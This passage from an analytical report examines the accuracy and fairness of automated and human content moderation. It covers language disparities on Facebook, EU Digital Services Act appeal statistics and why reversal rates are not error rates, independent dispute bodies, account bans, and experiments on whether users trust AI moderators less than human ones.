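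Whether this made moderation fairer depends on whether the extra reverts were right. TeBlunthuis and colleagues counted how often a third editor restored an edit that someone had undone, which suggests that the revert was a mistake. Among reverts of edits by people without accounts, the share overturned this way fell slightly at the "likely damaging" cut-off, from about 3.1% to 2.8%. The extra reverts therefore seem to have been no less accurate than the usual ones, although many wrongful reverts probably go unnoticed.

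The same flags had the opposite effect on another group. New editors often have an account but no profile page, so their names appear in red in the list volunteers see. At the "maybe damaging" cut-off, the flag raised the chance of a revert from 5.6% to 18.1% for editors without a profile page, but only from 4.0% to 7.4% for those with one. The gap between the two groups grew from 1.6 to 10.7 percentage points. Volunteers may have treated the flag and the red name together as stronger evidence than either alone, but the study did not test this.

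The software was biased against people without accounts, even though the volunteers who labelled its training examples could not see who had made each edit. It still reduced unequal treatment of these people at the two lower cut-offs, because the volunteers' own habits were more unequal than the flags. A biased tool is therefore best compared with the decisions people make without it. The volunteers could ignore the flags, so these results do not apply directly to platforms where software removes posts by itself.

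### Arabic and Hebrew on Facebook

Error rates can differ more between languages than between groups who share a language, because a platform may have a classifier for one language and none for another. The best-documented case is Facebook's moderation during the fighting between Israelis and Palestinians in May 2021. BSR, a consultancy that Meta had asked to review its conduct, reported in 2022 that the company had deleted Arabic posts about the violence at a far higher rate than Hebrew ones. According to The Intercept (2022), the disparity appeared in decisions by both people and software. Meta said that publishing its response did not mean it accepted any of the findings.

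A higher deletion rate for Arabic posts does not by itself prove bias, since those posts could have broken the rules more often. Digital Watch's *WS #219 Generative AI Llms in Content Moderation Rights Risks* (2025) reports better evidence from Marwa Fatafta of Access Now, a digital rights group, who told a 2025 panel that Meta had classifiers for hate speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew. Without a classifier, Facebook depended on users to report hateful posts in Hebrew, so it would probably have missed more of them than in Arabic even if both languages had the same share of violations.

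The University of Edinburgh's *Deleted posts on Middle East conflict broke no rules* describes a study of 448 Arabic posts about the 2021 conflict that Facebook had deleted. The researchers concluded that more than half should have stayed up, so the precision of these removals was below 50%. The result may not hold for all Arabic removals, and the study does not measure the gap between Arabic and Hebrew because it had no matching set of Hebrew posts.

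*Facebook's language gaps weaken screening of hate, terrorism* (Arab News, 2021) reports that Instagram briefly blocked the hashtag #AlAqsa, which refers to the mosque in Jerusalem, in May 2021 because its software had confused the mosque with a militant group. The mistake affected a whole topic at once. Like a classifier that treats "gay" as a sign of hate, the software relied on a name without accounting for what people meant by it.

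Sources disagree about what the most quoted number on Arabic moderation measures. It comes from internal Facebook documents that former employee Frances Haugen made public in 2021. According to the WIRED article *Facebook Is Everywhere; Its Moderation Is Nowhere Close*, a December 2020 document stated that the algorithms for detecting terrorist content in Arabic wrongly flagged posts 77% of the time. A Facebook spokesperson said the figure was wrong. MPR News' *Facebook's language gaps weaken screening of hate, terrorism* (2021) attributes the same 77% to human moderators. WIRED's version is more convincing because it gives the document's date and subject and includes the company's denial.

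The two articles also describe different error rates. MPR News writes that moderators flagged inoffensive Arabic posts as terrorist content 77% of the time. Taken literally, this is a false-positive rate, which is impossible in practice because Facebook would have flagged most of what its Arabic-speaking users wrote. The figure makes sense only as the share of flagged posts that were harmless, which means a precision of 23%.

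WIRED's description of this as "worse than a coin flip" is misleading. Flagging posts by coin flip would give a precision equal to the share of all posts that contain terrorist material, which is probably far below 1%. A precision of 23% would be much better than that, but still far too low for removing posts without human review. The figure is also six years old and comes from software that predates today's language models, so it should not be used as a current error rate, although Fatafta was still citing it in 2025.

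Arab News reports that, according to the documents, Facebook found it had been wrong in nearly half of the Arabic takedowns that were appealed. WIRED, citing the same documents, reports that nearly half of the disabled advertiser accounts whose owners appealed had been closed by mistake. These may be separate findings or two versions of one. Both cover only appeals, so neither gives an error rate for all decisions.

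Human moderators did not necessarily handle Arabic better than software. According to MPR News, many had few skills for the job and sometimes relied on Google Translate. Most were Moroccan and struggled with some of the roughly 30 dialects of Arabic. A speaker of Moroccan Arabic can easily misread a Syrian or Iraqi post, and vice versa. A company that counts Arabic as one language may therefore report that it has enough reviewers even though almost none of them understand some dialects.

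### Languages with little training data

Researchers call a language "low-resource" when it has little digital text for a model to learn from, even if many people speak it. Dhanaraj Thakur, research director at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a policy group that has studied moderation in several of these languages, gave Swahili, Tamil and Quechua as examples on the 2025 panel. He said their speakers wait longer for decisions and face more unjust removals and hidden restrictions on their posts than people who write in English.

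Swahili, Tamil and Quechua are also harder to moderate because they build long words out of many small parts, and a single part can reverse the meaning. In Swahili, *nitakupiga* means "I will hit you" and *sitakupiga* means "I will not hit you". A keyword filter that looks for the shared ending *-kupiga* would flag both. A language model can learn the difference, but it needs enough examples of each form, and a verb with a handful of forms in English can have hundreds in Swahili.

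In many former colonies, people use the colonial language for official matters and a local one in daily life, and may mix the two in one sentence. A system that identifies a post's language before choosing a classifier can send such a sentence to the wrong classifier. Training data that comes mainly from news and official documents may cause further errors, because abuse usually appears in informal speech.

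A platform that has no tools for a language usually misses violations in it. Many Filipinos work in private homes in the Middle East, and MPR News reports that Facebook's engineers struggled to detect accounts of abuse by employers because the company could not flag words in Tagalog. A low number of removals in a language can therefore mean either that users follow the rules or that the software can process little of what they write.

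These gaps have been described more often than measured. Thakur's comments give likely causes but no error rates that outsiders could compare with those for English. Comparing error rates across languages also requires equally reliable human labels in each language. Tonneau and colleagues' labellers agreed much less about hate speech in Spanish than in Turkish, so a classifier could score worse in Spanish partly because the Spanish labels were less consistent.

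Some developers are building smaller models for particular communities. Marlene Owizniak of the European Center for Nonprofit Law told the same panel that these perform comparably to larger models. They also give local speakers a say in what counts as abuse. But a small platform often has no practical alternative to one of the few large models, and any weakness of that model in Tamil or Quechua will affect every platform that uses it.

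### Meta's language claim and the European figures

Meta says its new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online and can adapt to regional code words, slang and the local meanings of emoji. Such wide coverage would be a large improvement if the systems worked equally well in all of these languages. But Meta has not published precision or recall for each language, so outsiders cannot tell how often the systems are right in each one.

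The 98% is also a share of people rather than languages. Someone who speaks Quechua and Spanish counts as covered by a system that handles only Spanish, even when they post in Quechua. If six billion people are online, the remaining 2% is 120 million people.

The only regular figures by language are those published under European law, and they vary widely. In the first half of 2025, Meta reversed about four times as large a share of its automated actions against ordinary Facebook posts in Maltese as in Slovenian. Both are small languages, so the number of speakers cannot explain the gap. But the rates could differ even if the software were equally accurate in both languages, because speakers of one may appeal more often.

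The Digital Services Act requires these figures only for the EU's 24 official languages. That excludes Arabic, Swahili, Tamil and Quechua, as well as languages widely spoken in Europe, such as Turkish and Russian. Trujillo and colleagues found that several companies did not report by language, so even the required figures are incomplete.

Meta's worldwide averages don't show how accurate removals are in each language. Suppose a language accounts for 1% of removals and precision in that language falls from 90% to 50%. Half of the removals in that language would then be wrongful, but the worldwide average would fall by only 0.4 percentage points.

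## Appeals and what they reveal about errors

Users who think a platform has made a mistake can often appeal. Platforms and outside bodies publish how many appeals succeed, but the users who appeal are not a random sample of everyone affected by moderation.

### The route after a removal

In the EU, an appeal starts from the statement of reasons. Under Article 17 of the DSA, the platform must use this statement to give the facts behind its decision, disclose any use of software in making it and explain how the user can contest it.

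Article 20 lets the user complain to the platform free of charge. People who reported a post can also complain if the platform left it up. If a complaint shows that a removed post broke neither the law nor the platform's rules, the platform must restore it. According to the copy of the law in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, qualified staff must supervise these decisions, and the platform may not make them "solely on the basis of automated means". The law is less clear about how much a person has to do. A reviewer who glances at a model's recommendation and approves it might satisfy the law's wording without serving its purpose.

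Under Article 21, the user can also take the case to an independent dispute body. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, lists nine of these bodies in eight EU countries. Users generally pay nothing, because the platform covers the cost. The rulings are not binding, but platforms must engage with them in good faith. Eder and Russo work for one of these bodies, User Rights in Berlin, so they have an interest in the system's success.

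Elsewhere, users' options for appeal depend mostly on the platform. Facebook and Instagram users can appeal to the Oversight Board about a post, but not about penalties on their accounts (Engadget, *Meta's Oversight Board wants to expand its powers in 2026*, 2025).

### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users contested 165 million decisions through platforms' own complaint systems in two years, and that platforms reversed 30% of them. The share was higher in the second half of 2025, when the largest platforms fully or partly reversed 39.1% of 45.3 million complaints, according to the platform reports that Maynard added up in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*. Google Search received another 17.8 million complaints but did not disclose the outcomes.

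None of these percentages is the share of all decisions that were wrong. In this invented example, two platforms each remove 10,000 posts and decide every appeal correctly:

| | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful removals | 1,000 (10%) | 2,000 (20%) |
| Appeals against wrongful removals | 200 | 200 |
| Appeals against correct removals | 180 | 800 |
| Successful appeals | 200 of 380 (53%) | 200 of 1,000 (20%) |

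Platform B makes twice as many mistakes, but its reversal rate is less than half of platform A's. Let *e* be the share of removals that are wrongful, *a* the share of wrongly removed posts whose authors appeal, and *b* the same share for correctly removed posts. The reversal rate is then

*ea* / (*ea* + (1 − *e*)*b*).

It equals *e* only if *a* and *b* are the same, which is unlikely because people who know they broke a rule have less reason to appeal.

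Comparing platforms by their reversal rates can be misleading. In the second half of 2025, TikTok reversed 46.2% of the decisions users complained about and YouTube 9.6%. Yet the precision figures the two companies reported for the same period imply that only 2.4% of TikTok's automated removals were wrongful, compared with about 14% of YouTube's removals of user content. By the formula, both sets of figures could be right only if TikTok users were about 35 times as likely to complain about a wrongful removal as about a correct one, and YouTube users a third less likely.

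The comparison is rough because complaints also cover accounts, human decisions and reported posts that stayed up. Even so, YouTube's result may mean that it receives a very large number of baseless complaints, or that it rejects many sound ones. Maynard notes that YouTube imposed about 1.5 million suspensions for "manifestly unfounded complaints", which fits the first explanation, but YouTube itself decided which complaints were unfounded.

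A platform can also reverse a decision that was reasonable when it was made. The online shop SHEIN reversed 93.5% of contested decisions, and Google Shopping reversed 90.3%. Some of these reversals may have come after sellers supplied a missing document or corrected a product description, in which case the original removals would have been justified.

Appeals are more informative when they concern the same file. Meta once added a cartoon of Colombian police beating a man to its list of banned images, so its software removed copies automatically. According to *Meta facebook oversight board decisions automated image takedowns extremist groups*, a 2022 article from The Verge, 215 people appealed and 98% won. Because they had all posted the same picture, their success strongly suggests that the removals nobody appealed were wrongful too. Meta still kept the cartoon on the list until the Oversight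 Board took up the case. A platform could avoid this by rechecking any banned file after a few successful appeals.

A sudden change in the reversal rate can also be a warning. In 2020, the share of successful appeals at YouTube doubled after software took over much of the reviewers' work.

### What independent reviewers found

Appeals Centre Europe, a dispute body certified under Article 21, covers six platforms, including Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube. When it accepts a case, it asks the platform for the content and judges whether the decision followed the platform's own rules, including any exceptions based on human rights. The Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* gives these results for April 2025 to March 2026, counting only cases in which its staff could see the content:

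| What the user contested | Decisions | Overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Removal of a post | nearly 600 | 52% |
| A reported post left up | more than 2,100 | 63% |
| Suspension of an account | fewer than 150 | 35% |
| All cases | 2,907 | 59% |

One of the overturned removals involved a nude picture by a Czech photographer. The photographer had blurred the nipples, as Meta's rules require, and Meta restored the picture after the ruling.

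About three-quarters of the decisions concerned posts that a platform had left up, so the 59% mostly reflects missed violations. It also depends heavily on who complained. Three organisations that campaign against hate speech brought more than 1,000 of these cases, and the Appeals Centre overturned 68% of the platforms' decisions in them. For everyone else's complaints about posts left up, the share works out at a little under 60%. Groups that know the rules can choose clear violations to complain about. In another batch of complaints, about racist comments after a football match between Liverpool and Galatasaray, the Appeals Centre overturned all 20 decisions it had reviewed.

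The Appeals Centre decided another 7,378 cases in the user's favour by default, because the platform had not sent the content. These decisions are not evidence of whether the platform was right. Counting them as ordinary rulings would raise users' success rate from 59% to 88%.

Default rulings probably inflate other figures too. Maynard reports that platforms lost 85.5% of the 7,770 out-of-court disputes decided in the second half of 2025. Rulings on missing content are a simpler explanation for much of this than Maynard's suggestions that stronger cases may reach this stage or that platforms may judge themselves too generously. Eder and colleagues report that 84.4% of completed cases at User Rights went against the platform, compared with 72.1% of those that had a full legal review.

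Out-of-court disputes are also extremely rare. Users submitted 14,989 in that half-year, or about one for every 3,000 complaints that platforms decided themselves.

Platforms often do not follow the rulings. Of the more than 1,000 rulings in the three organisations' cases, the Appeals Centre knows of only a handful that platforms carried out. In disputes handled by User Rights, TikTok's final treatment of the content matched the recommended outcome nearly 90% of the time, compared with about 13% for Meta's platforms. A platform may sincerely disagree with a ruling, since independent reviewers can also misread a post. But if it neither sends the content nor explains its refusal, outsiders cannot tell reasonable disagreement from indifference.

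### Comparing reversals of automated and human decisions

If platforms published separate reversal rates for decisions by software and by people, readers could at least see which kind appeals overturn more often. The European Commission's template for DSA reports does not require this. It divides complaints by the type of restriction and the outcome, but not by whether software or a person made the original decision. The number of automated decisions and the accuracy of the software appear in a different part of the report. Information about the accuracy of human reviewers is optional.

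The public database of moderation decisions cannot supply the missing data, because outsiders cannot match its entries with later complaints. Meta's earlier "automation overturn rate" covered only decisions made by software.

Comparing reversal rates for automated and human decisions would not show which kind is more accurate. Reviewers usually get the harder posts, so appeals could overturn more of their decisions even if reviewers were more accurate than software on the same posts. Users may also be more likely to appeal when they believe no person looked at their post. And if software also handles the appeal, it may repeat its original mistake, which would make automated decisions look more accurate than they are.

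A fairer test of software against human reviewers would ignore appeals. The platform would draw random samples of removals by each, match them by type of violation and difficulty, and have experts judge them without knowing whether software or a person made each decision. Meta could publish separate results for software and reviewers from the removals it already relabels, if it recorded which of them made each original decision.

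### When a platform closes an account

A wrongful ban can do more harm than a wrongful removal, because the user can lose their photographs, contacts and customers rather than one post. If banning an innocent user is 20 times as bad as leaving a rule-breaker's account open, then under the cut-off rule the platform should ban an account only if it is more than 95% likely to deserve it. When child abuse is suspected, leaving the account open can also do grave harm, which justifies acting on weaker evidence. A quick and careful appeal then matters more, because it limits how long an innocent user suffers.

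In August 2025, the BBC's *Angry, confused and worried about police* reported that more than 500 people had contacted it about Instagram and Facebook bans they considered mistaken. Many said Meta had wrongly accused them of breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation. Yassmine Boussihmed, who runs a dress shop in the Netherlands, lost an account with more than 5,000 followers under a different rule on "account integrity". A man with advanced lung cancer lost access to his support groups for 12 days. Meta acknowledged a problem with mistaken bans of Facebook groups but denied a wider problem.

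Users mainly blamed AI for the bans and for how their appeals were handled, but human review did not always help. A former teacher from London, whom the BBC calls Ryan, lost his account in May over an accusation of child sexual exploitation. The BBC understands that a human moderator checked the case in June and confirmed the ban. Instagram apologised and restored the account in late July, then banned him again hours after the BBC asked about his case. Meta restored other accounts after questions from the BBC, so some reversals may depend on press attention as well as on the appeal.

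These complaints do not show how often bans are wrong. McConnell writes in *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed* that Meta disables billions of accounts a year, many of them for legitimate reasons. If it disabled one billion and one ban in 10,000 was a mistake, 100,000 accounts would be wrongly disabled. The 36,000 signatures on a petition against the bans are therefore compatible with either a very low error rate or a much higher one.

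Independent review has added little evidence. By March 2026, the Appeals Centre had received more than 14,000 requests about suspended accounts, of which just over 5,000 were eligible. Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible cases involving Facebook and Instagram. In some cases platforms said they could not find the content, and in others they sent only the text of the user's profile. The 35% overturn rate for accounts may not represent even the eligible cases, because platforms may have found it easier to supply content when the violation was clear. The Appeals Centre also excludes disputes about child sexual abuse material, so it probably cannot help many of the people who reported facing the most serious accusations.

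### The Oversight Board's work on accounts and automation

The Oversight Board's first review of an account ban, *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (June 2026), concerns an Instagram user with more than 70,000 followers who had posted pictures of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. The Board agreed that Meta was right to close the account. But Meta acted on the threats only after the journalist complained to employees she knew, and only on the second review they arranged. The case therefore involved a missed violation as well as a justified ban. Meta chose the case itself, so the result is not evidence that its bans are usually correct.

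In more than 750 public comments on the case, many people said they did not know why Meta had banned them, could not appeal, or had lost an appeal within moments. The comments are one-sided, and the Oversight Board calls many of the experiences anecdotal, but they led the Board to set out principles for appeals. It says users should be able to explain in writing why a ban is wrong, and platforms should prioritize human review in borderline cases. It does not consider an appeal effective if the same automated process just reviews the same evidence again. The Board also wants platforms to tell users what part automation played and to publish the number of bans under each rule.

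It also criticizes the lack of milder penalties. Meta does not temporarily suspend Instagram accounts for breaking its rules. It only stops users from broadcasting live before a permanent ban, and people with 1,000 followers or fewer cannot do that anyway. A temporary suspension would reduce the harm of a mistake and give the company time to check.

The principles are not formal recommendations, and users still cannot bring account cases to the Board themselves.

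In October 2026, the Oversight Board opened a consultation, *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation*, on how these models compare with classifiers and human reviewers, when they should pass cases to people, how appeals should work and how outsiders could audit the results. The Board will draw on early, confidential access to Meta's new system. That could produce the first outside assessment of Meta's accuracy claims, but the public could check it only if Meta allowed the Board to publish the underlying figures. In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, its response to Meta's March announcement, the Board had already urged the company to share its test results.

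Appeals rarely uncover some moderation mistakes. In its response to the consultation, CyberWell (2026), a nonprofit that tracks online antisemitism, describes an AI-generated Instagram video that celebrated the Holocaust and used a juice box emoji to mean "Jews", because "juice" sounds like "Jews". Such a post reaches an appeal only if someone recognises the code, reports the video and then contests the platform's decision to leave it up.

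## Whether people trust machine moderators less than human ones

Many of the people who told the BBC about mistaken Instagram and Facebook bans blamed AI, although a human moderator had apparently confirmed at least one of those bans. Anyone who unfairly loses an account has reason to be angry, whoever made the decision, so complaints do not show whether people object to moderation because a machine does it. Researchers test this by keeping the decision the same and changing only whether they tell participants that a human or a machine made it.

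### How the experiments work

In the standard experiment, participants read a post and learn that a platform has removed it. The researchers randomly assign each participant a removal notice that names a human moderator, AI or, in some studies, both. Participants then rate the decision, usually on a scale from 1 to 7. Suppose the average trust rating is 5.3 among people who read the "human" notice and 5.0 among those who read the "AI" notice. Because the post and the decision are identical, the gap of 0.3 must come from the label or from chance.

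In studies of this question, the researchers usually choose both the post and the outcome, so no actual moderation takes place. The ratings therefore measure how people react to being told that a human or a machine made the decision, which may have little to do with how accurate human and machine moderators are.

The questions cover several attitudes that can change independently of each other. Outcome fairness is whether the post deserved removal, and procedural fairness is whether the platform reached its decision properly. Legitimacy is whether the moderator has the right to decide. Trust is whether the moderator is honest and well-intentioned, and transparency is whether users get enough information to understand the removal.

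### The largest experiment

Gonçalves, Weber and colleagues (2021), in *Common sense or censorship*, surveyed 2,870 people in the United States, the Netherlands and Portugal in April 2020. Facebook funded the study but, according to the researchers, had no part in designing or reporting it. Each participant saw an offensive post and then a notice that the platform had removed it for breaking its guidelines. The experiment varied three things at once:

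- The post contained either profanity or hate speech. The hate speech targeted Mexicans in the American version, Brazilians in the Portuguese one and foreigners in the Dutch one.
- The moderator was either an employee with a common first name, such as John, or an algorithm called ModerHate.
- The notice gave no further explanation, linked to the community guidelines, or named the specific offence.

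Gonçalves and colleagues found no significant difference in how people rated human and algorithmic moderators on outcome fairness, procedural fairness, legitimacy or trust. The type of content removed and the participants' country mattered much more. Depending on the country, people rated the removal of hate speech between 0.8 and 1.2 points fairer than the removal of profanity. Portuguese participants rated the outcomes about 0.7 points fairer than Americans did.

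Transparency was the exception. These are the average ratings, adjusted for participants' views on immigrants and on the post itself:

| What the notice contained | Algorithm | Human moderator |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 4.90 | 4.66 |
| A link to the guidelines | 5.00 | 5.02 |
| The specific offence | 5.26 | 5.33 |

When the notice gave no explanation, the algorithm scored about a quarter of a point higher than the human, although both notices gave equally little information. The gap disappeared once the notice included a link or a reason. Averaged over the three kinds of notice, the algorithm scored 5.05 and the human 5.00, so the finding that people consider algorithms more transparent applies mainly to notices that explain nothing. The algorithm's advantage was, if anything, smaller for hate speech, which is some evidence against the possibility that the name "ModerHate" hinted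 at the missing reason in a way that "John" did not, since the hint would have been most useful there.

Linking to the guidelines lowered an algorithmic moderator's ratings by 0.28 points for outcome fairness and 0.26 for trust, compared with giving no explanation. For a human moderator, the published coefficients imply almost no change in outcome fairness and a drop of only 0.07 in trust. Gonçalves and colleagues suggest that people expect algorithms to give them something personal and that a general rulebook disappoints them, but the experiment did not test this. A platform can avoid the problem by naming the offence in the notice. Doing so did no measurable harm to trust or fairness, and it raised transparency for both kinds of moderator.

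The main estimate for trust describes only a profane post removed without explanation, because the statistical model lets the effect of the label vary with the post and the notice. When the notice named the offence, the coefficients imply that people trusted the human moderator more than the algorithm, by 0.17 points for profanity and 0.21 for hate speech. These gaps are small, about a sixth of the typical spread in people's answers. They go against the study's prediction that algorithms would gain more than humans from giving a specific reason.

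Gonçalves and colleagues also expected people to prefer human moderators for hate speech, because it depends more on context than swearing does. They found no such preference, but the posts they used made this a weak test. In a trial run, people rated the "hate speech" post less than one point more hateful than the "profanity" post. Both posts were plainly offensive, so participants saw the algorithm get an easy decision right. Earlier research found that people lose confidence in an algorithm more readily than in a person after seeing either make a mistake.

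### Ambiguous posts

In *Shall AI moderators be made visible* (Ozanne, Bhandari and colleagues, 2022), nearly 400 people tested what they believed was a new social network for sharing pictures of food. They logged in at least twice a day for two days, and the other "users" were bots programmed by the researchers. Participants saw a moderated comment in which one bot harassed another. The researchers made the harassment either obvious or ambiguous, and the site attributed the moderation to other users, to AI or to nobody in particular.

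People trusted the decision less when AI had made it than when other users had. They were also less inclined to see the moderation system as accountable, which in this study meant acting in the interest of all users. According to a Newswise summary of the study, these doubts arose only over the ambiguous comment. When the harassment was obvious, people trusted AI and other users about equally.

The human moderators in this experiment were other users, not employees, so participants may have been expressing a preference for the community over the company. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because when a comment was ambiguous, participants also questioned an AI moderator more than one the site did not identify.

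Ozanne and colleagues found no difference in how fair or objective the moderation seemed, or in how well people felt they understood it. People can apparently accept that a machine was impartial and still doubt that it understood an ambiguous remark. Ambiguous remarks are the kind of case that platforms have most recently begun to give to language models.

### Two opposite beliefs about machines

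Psychologists explain such reactions with the "machine heuristic", a mental shortcut in which people judge a decision by what they believe about machines in general. They may believe that machines are more accurate and precise than people, or that machines cannot make subjective judgements that depend on nuance. A notice that mentions AI can bring either belief to mind.

These opposite reactions can cancel out in an average. Suppose the word "AI" raises trust by half a point among 50 people who think machines are objective and lowers it by half a point among 50 who think machines miss nuance. The average effect is zero, even though the label changed everyone's answer.

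In *When AI moderates online content* (2022), Molina and Sundar found this kind of mixed reaction among 676 people. Participants saw posts containing hate speech or suicidal thoughts, each with a decision to flag it as harmful or not. The researchers labelled the decision as made by AI, a human or both. On average, people trusted AI as much as humans, but their trust depended on which belief the label brought to mind.

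In the experiment, some participants received no explanation of the system, some saw a list of words it used to classify posts, and some could add their own words. Adding words increased trust because it gave people a sense of control. According to Penn State's *Users trust AI as much as humans for flagging problematic content*, those who contributed to an AI-selected list trusted the AI as much as they trusted a human.

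The added trust would be deserved only if a real platform used those suggestions. The experiment measured how people felt after contributing, not whether their suggestions made the classifier more accurate. A platform that collected suggestions and ignored them might raise trust just as much, at least until users noticed.

The machine heuristic fits the results on ambiguous posts. Recognising obvious harassment takes little feel for nuance, so the belief that machines lack it matters less there than when a remark is ambiguous. But the theory can also explain a preference for machines, a preference for humans or no difference at all, if researchers decide afterwards which belief was stronger. Predicting in advance who will react in which way would be a harder test.

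### Who trusts machines more

*Does distrust in humans predict greater trust in AI* (2024), also by Molina and Sundar, examines which people trust AI moderation more. Participants saw one of four posts with a decision credited to AI, a human or both, then answered questions about themselves. People who distrusted other people tended to hold the positive belief about machines and to trust AI moderation more. "Power users", who are experienced with technology, tended to trust it less because they thought machines miss nuance. Fear of AI also helped to predict which belief people held.

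The effect of distrust makes sense if people see moderation as a choice between two flawed options, since someone who expects a human moderator to be biased may prefer a machine without thinking highly of it. Conservatives also trusted AI moderation more, according to Penn State's *People who distrust fellow humans show greater trust in artificial intelligence*, and the researchers suggest this may be because they distrust the media and social media companies.

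These findings are less certain than those about labels. Researchers can assign a label at random, but not a person's politics or experience, so something else that conservatives or power users have in common could explain their answers. Participants also described themselves after seeing the moderation system, which may have influenced their answers about their trust in AI. Both of Molina and Sundar's papers report 676 participants and a very similar procedure, so they probably draw on the same experiment. If so, the second does not independently confirm the first.

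Molina suggests that platforms could use these differences by stressing human involvement to people who doubt machines and the accuracy of AI to people who admire them. In the same announcement, Sundar instead advises telling people with too much faith in AI about its limitations. His advice is easier to defend, because telling admirers how accurate AI is would raise their trust whether or not that trust was warranted.

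### People who report cyberbullying

Most of these participants were bystanders with nothing at stake. A 2026 experiment on cyberbullying put some of its participants in the position of a victim. The final analysis included 304 people, who used a chat service invented for the study. They believed they were chatting with real people, but the other users were chatbots. One of the bots bullied either the participant or someone else in the chat. When participants reported the bully, the service told them that a human team, a trained AI or both would review the report.

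The AI label strengthened both beliefs about machines. Through the positive belief, it raised people's willingness to comply with the eventual decision by an estimated 0.09 on the study's scale, and through the negative one it lowered it by 0.08, so the two effects nearly cancelled out. The label also raised people's confidence that reporting would work and their intention to report again through the positive belief, but had no clear effect on either through the negative one.

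The researchers could randomise the label but not the beliefs, which they measured afterwards. People who already felt good about reporting may have described the machine more favourably. The estimates are also small, and their margins of error reach almost to zero.

Victims told that AI would review their report believed more strongly that machines miss nuance than victims told to expect a human, with average ratings of 4.77 and 4.21. Among bystanders, the AI label mainly strengthened the positive belief about machines, from 4.31 to 4.68, though that difference could easily be due to chance. A direct test found no significant difference between victims and bystanders in how the label affected either belief, so the results don't establish that victims want a human while bystanders are happy with a machine. The researchers recommend telling victims when a person will review their case. This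 experiment gives that advice little support, though it may be sensible on other grounds, such as a victim's need for sympathy.

As a check, participants in the study indicated who would review their report on a scale from 1 (a human) to 7 (AI). People in the AI group answered 6.5 on average and mostly agreed with one another. People in the human group averaged 2.6, but their answers were spread about twice as widely. Some of them evidently did not believe that a person would read the report. The label "human" may lose some of its effect in future studies as more users assume that platforms automate everything.

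People whose posts are removed are harder to study this way. Gonçalves and colleagues point out that researchers would have to prompt people to write hateful messages, which raises ethical problems. A 2019 study of Reddit by Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert offers a partial substitute. According to Gonçalves and colleagues, it found that users behaved the same way after a removal whether a person or a bot explained it. However, Reddit's human moderators are volunteers, and people can resent a decision without changing how they post.

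### Moderation by people and machines together

Large platforms mostly combine software and human reviewers, so notices that credit both are closest to real practice. Wang and Kim (2023), in *Content Moderation on Social Media*, asked 478 people to judge the removal of hate speech against Muslims or gay people. A notice attributed the removal to AI, a human or both, and either explained it or did not. Overall, people found the decision equally trustworthy and were equally willing to accept it whoever had made it.

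Wang and Kim found that when the notice included an explanation, people trusted a joint decision by a human and AI more than one by a human alone, and this trust made them more willing to accept it. But the effect was significant only for hate speech against Muslims, and the joint decision did better than a human alone, not better than AI alone, so the result is weak evidence for advertising human involvement. In the cyberbullying experiment, crediting both a human and AI also made no significant difference to either belief about machines.

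A joint label gives users little information about how a platform divides the work between humans and AI. Participants in the cyberbullying experiment were not told whether the human or the AI had the final say, which may be what they most wanted to know.

### Asking about machines in general

Some surveys ask about AI in the abstract instead of showing people a specific content removal. Kreps, George and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the artificial intelligence "Trust paradox"*, surveyed 1,008 Americans in October 2022 about the use of AI in armed drones, surgery, police surveillance, driverless cars and content moderation. Respondents tended to support using AI more than they trusted it, most clearly for police surveillance. People who say they support AI moderation may therefore still not trust it.

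Martel, Berinsky and colleagues (2025), in *Perceived legitimacy of layperson and expert content moderators*, asked 3,000 Americans in the summer of 2023 who should decide whether online content is harmfully misleading. Participants rated the legitimacy of possible decision-makers on a seven-point scale, imagining that they disagreed with each one's decision. They gave a computer algorithm about 3.0, only 0.2 more than a coin flip and 1.2 less than a panel of experts in the subject.

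Most of that gap reflects a preference for expertise rather than for humans. Three ordinary users of the platform scored only about 0.2 points higher than the algorithm, and the head of the social media company scored about 0.2 points lower. Whether people trust humans more than algorithms therefore depends on who the humans are.

Martel and colleagues found that Republicans, Democrats and independents gave similar ratings to a group of options that included the algorithm, the coin flip and the company head. This seems to conflict with the finding that conservatives trust AI moderation more, but the two studies asked different questions, and the grouping could hide a difference over algorithms alone.

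The abstract questions differ from the standard experiment in two ways that probably make machines look worse. Participants in Martel and colleagues' survey rated 20 decision-makers in pairs, so they mainly had to think about who decided. Gonçalves and colleagues' participants saw a single moderator and an offensive post that most were glad to see removed. Martel and colleagues' participants also saw no decision and had to imagine one they disagreed with. In *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022) found that whether people agreed with a decision affected how legitimate they thought it was more than who had made it. A poll about "AI moderation" may therefore poorly predict how people will react to a removal they agree with.

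### Whether "no difference" means equal trust

An experiment can fail to find a difference because none exists or because it had too few participants. If two groups have *n*₁ and *n*₂ people and the answers have a standard deviation of *s*, the smallest real difference that the experiment would detect four times out of five is roughly

2.8 × *s* × √(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂).

In Gonçalves and colleagues' data, the standard deviation for trust was about 1.3 points. The table uses that figure for every experiment, and an assumed even split of participants where the exact group sizes are unknown.

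| Experiment | People per type of moderator | Smallest gap it would usually detect | Main result for AI compared with humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gonçalves and colleagues | about 1,435 | 0.14 points | No significant gap in trust or fairness |
| Molina and Sundar | about 225 | 0.34 points | Equal trust on average |
| Wang and Kim | about 160 | 0.41 points | No significant gap in trust |
| Ozanne and colleagues | about 130 | 0.45 points | Less trust in AI, mainly for ambiguous posts |
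| Cyberbullying reports | 109 (AI), 90 (human) | 0.52 points | Opposite beliefs that nearly cancelled out |

The smaller experiments would usually have missed a gap of 0.2 points, which is about what Gonçalves and colleagues' results imply when the notice named the offence. They are good evidence against a strong general aversion to machine moderators but cannot rule out a mild one. Comparisons within smaller groups are weaker still. Molina and Sundar divided 676 people among 18 combinations of moderator, transparency and decision, with fewer than 40 in each.

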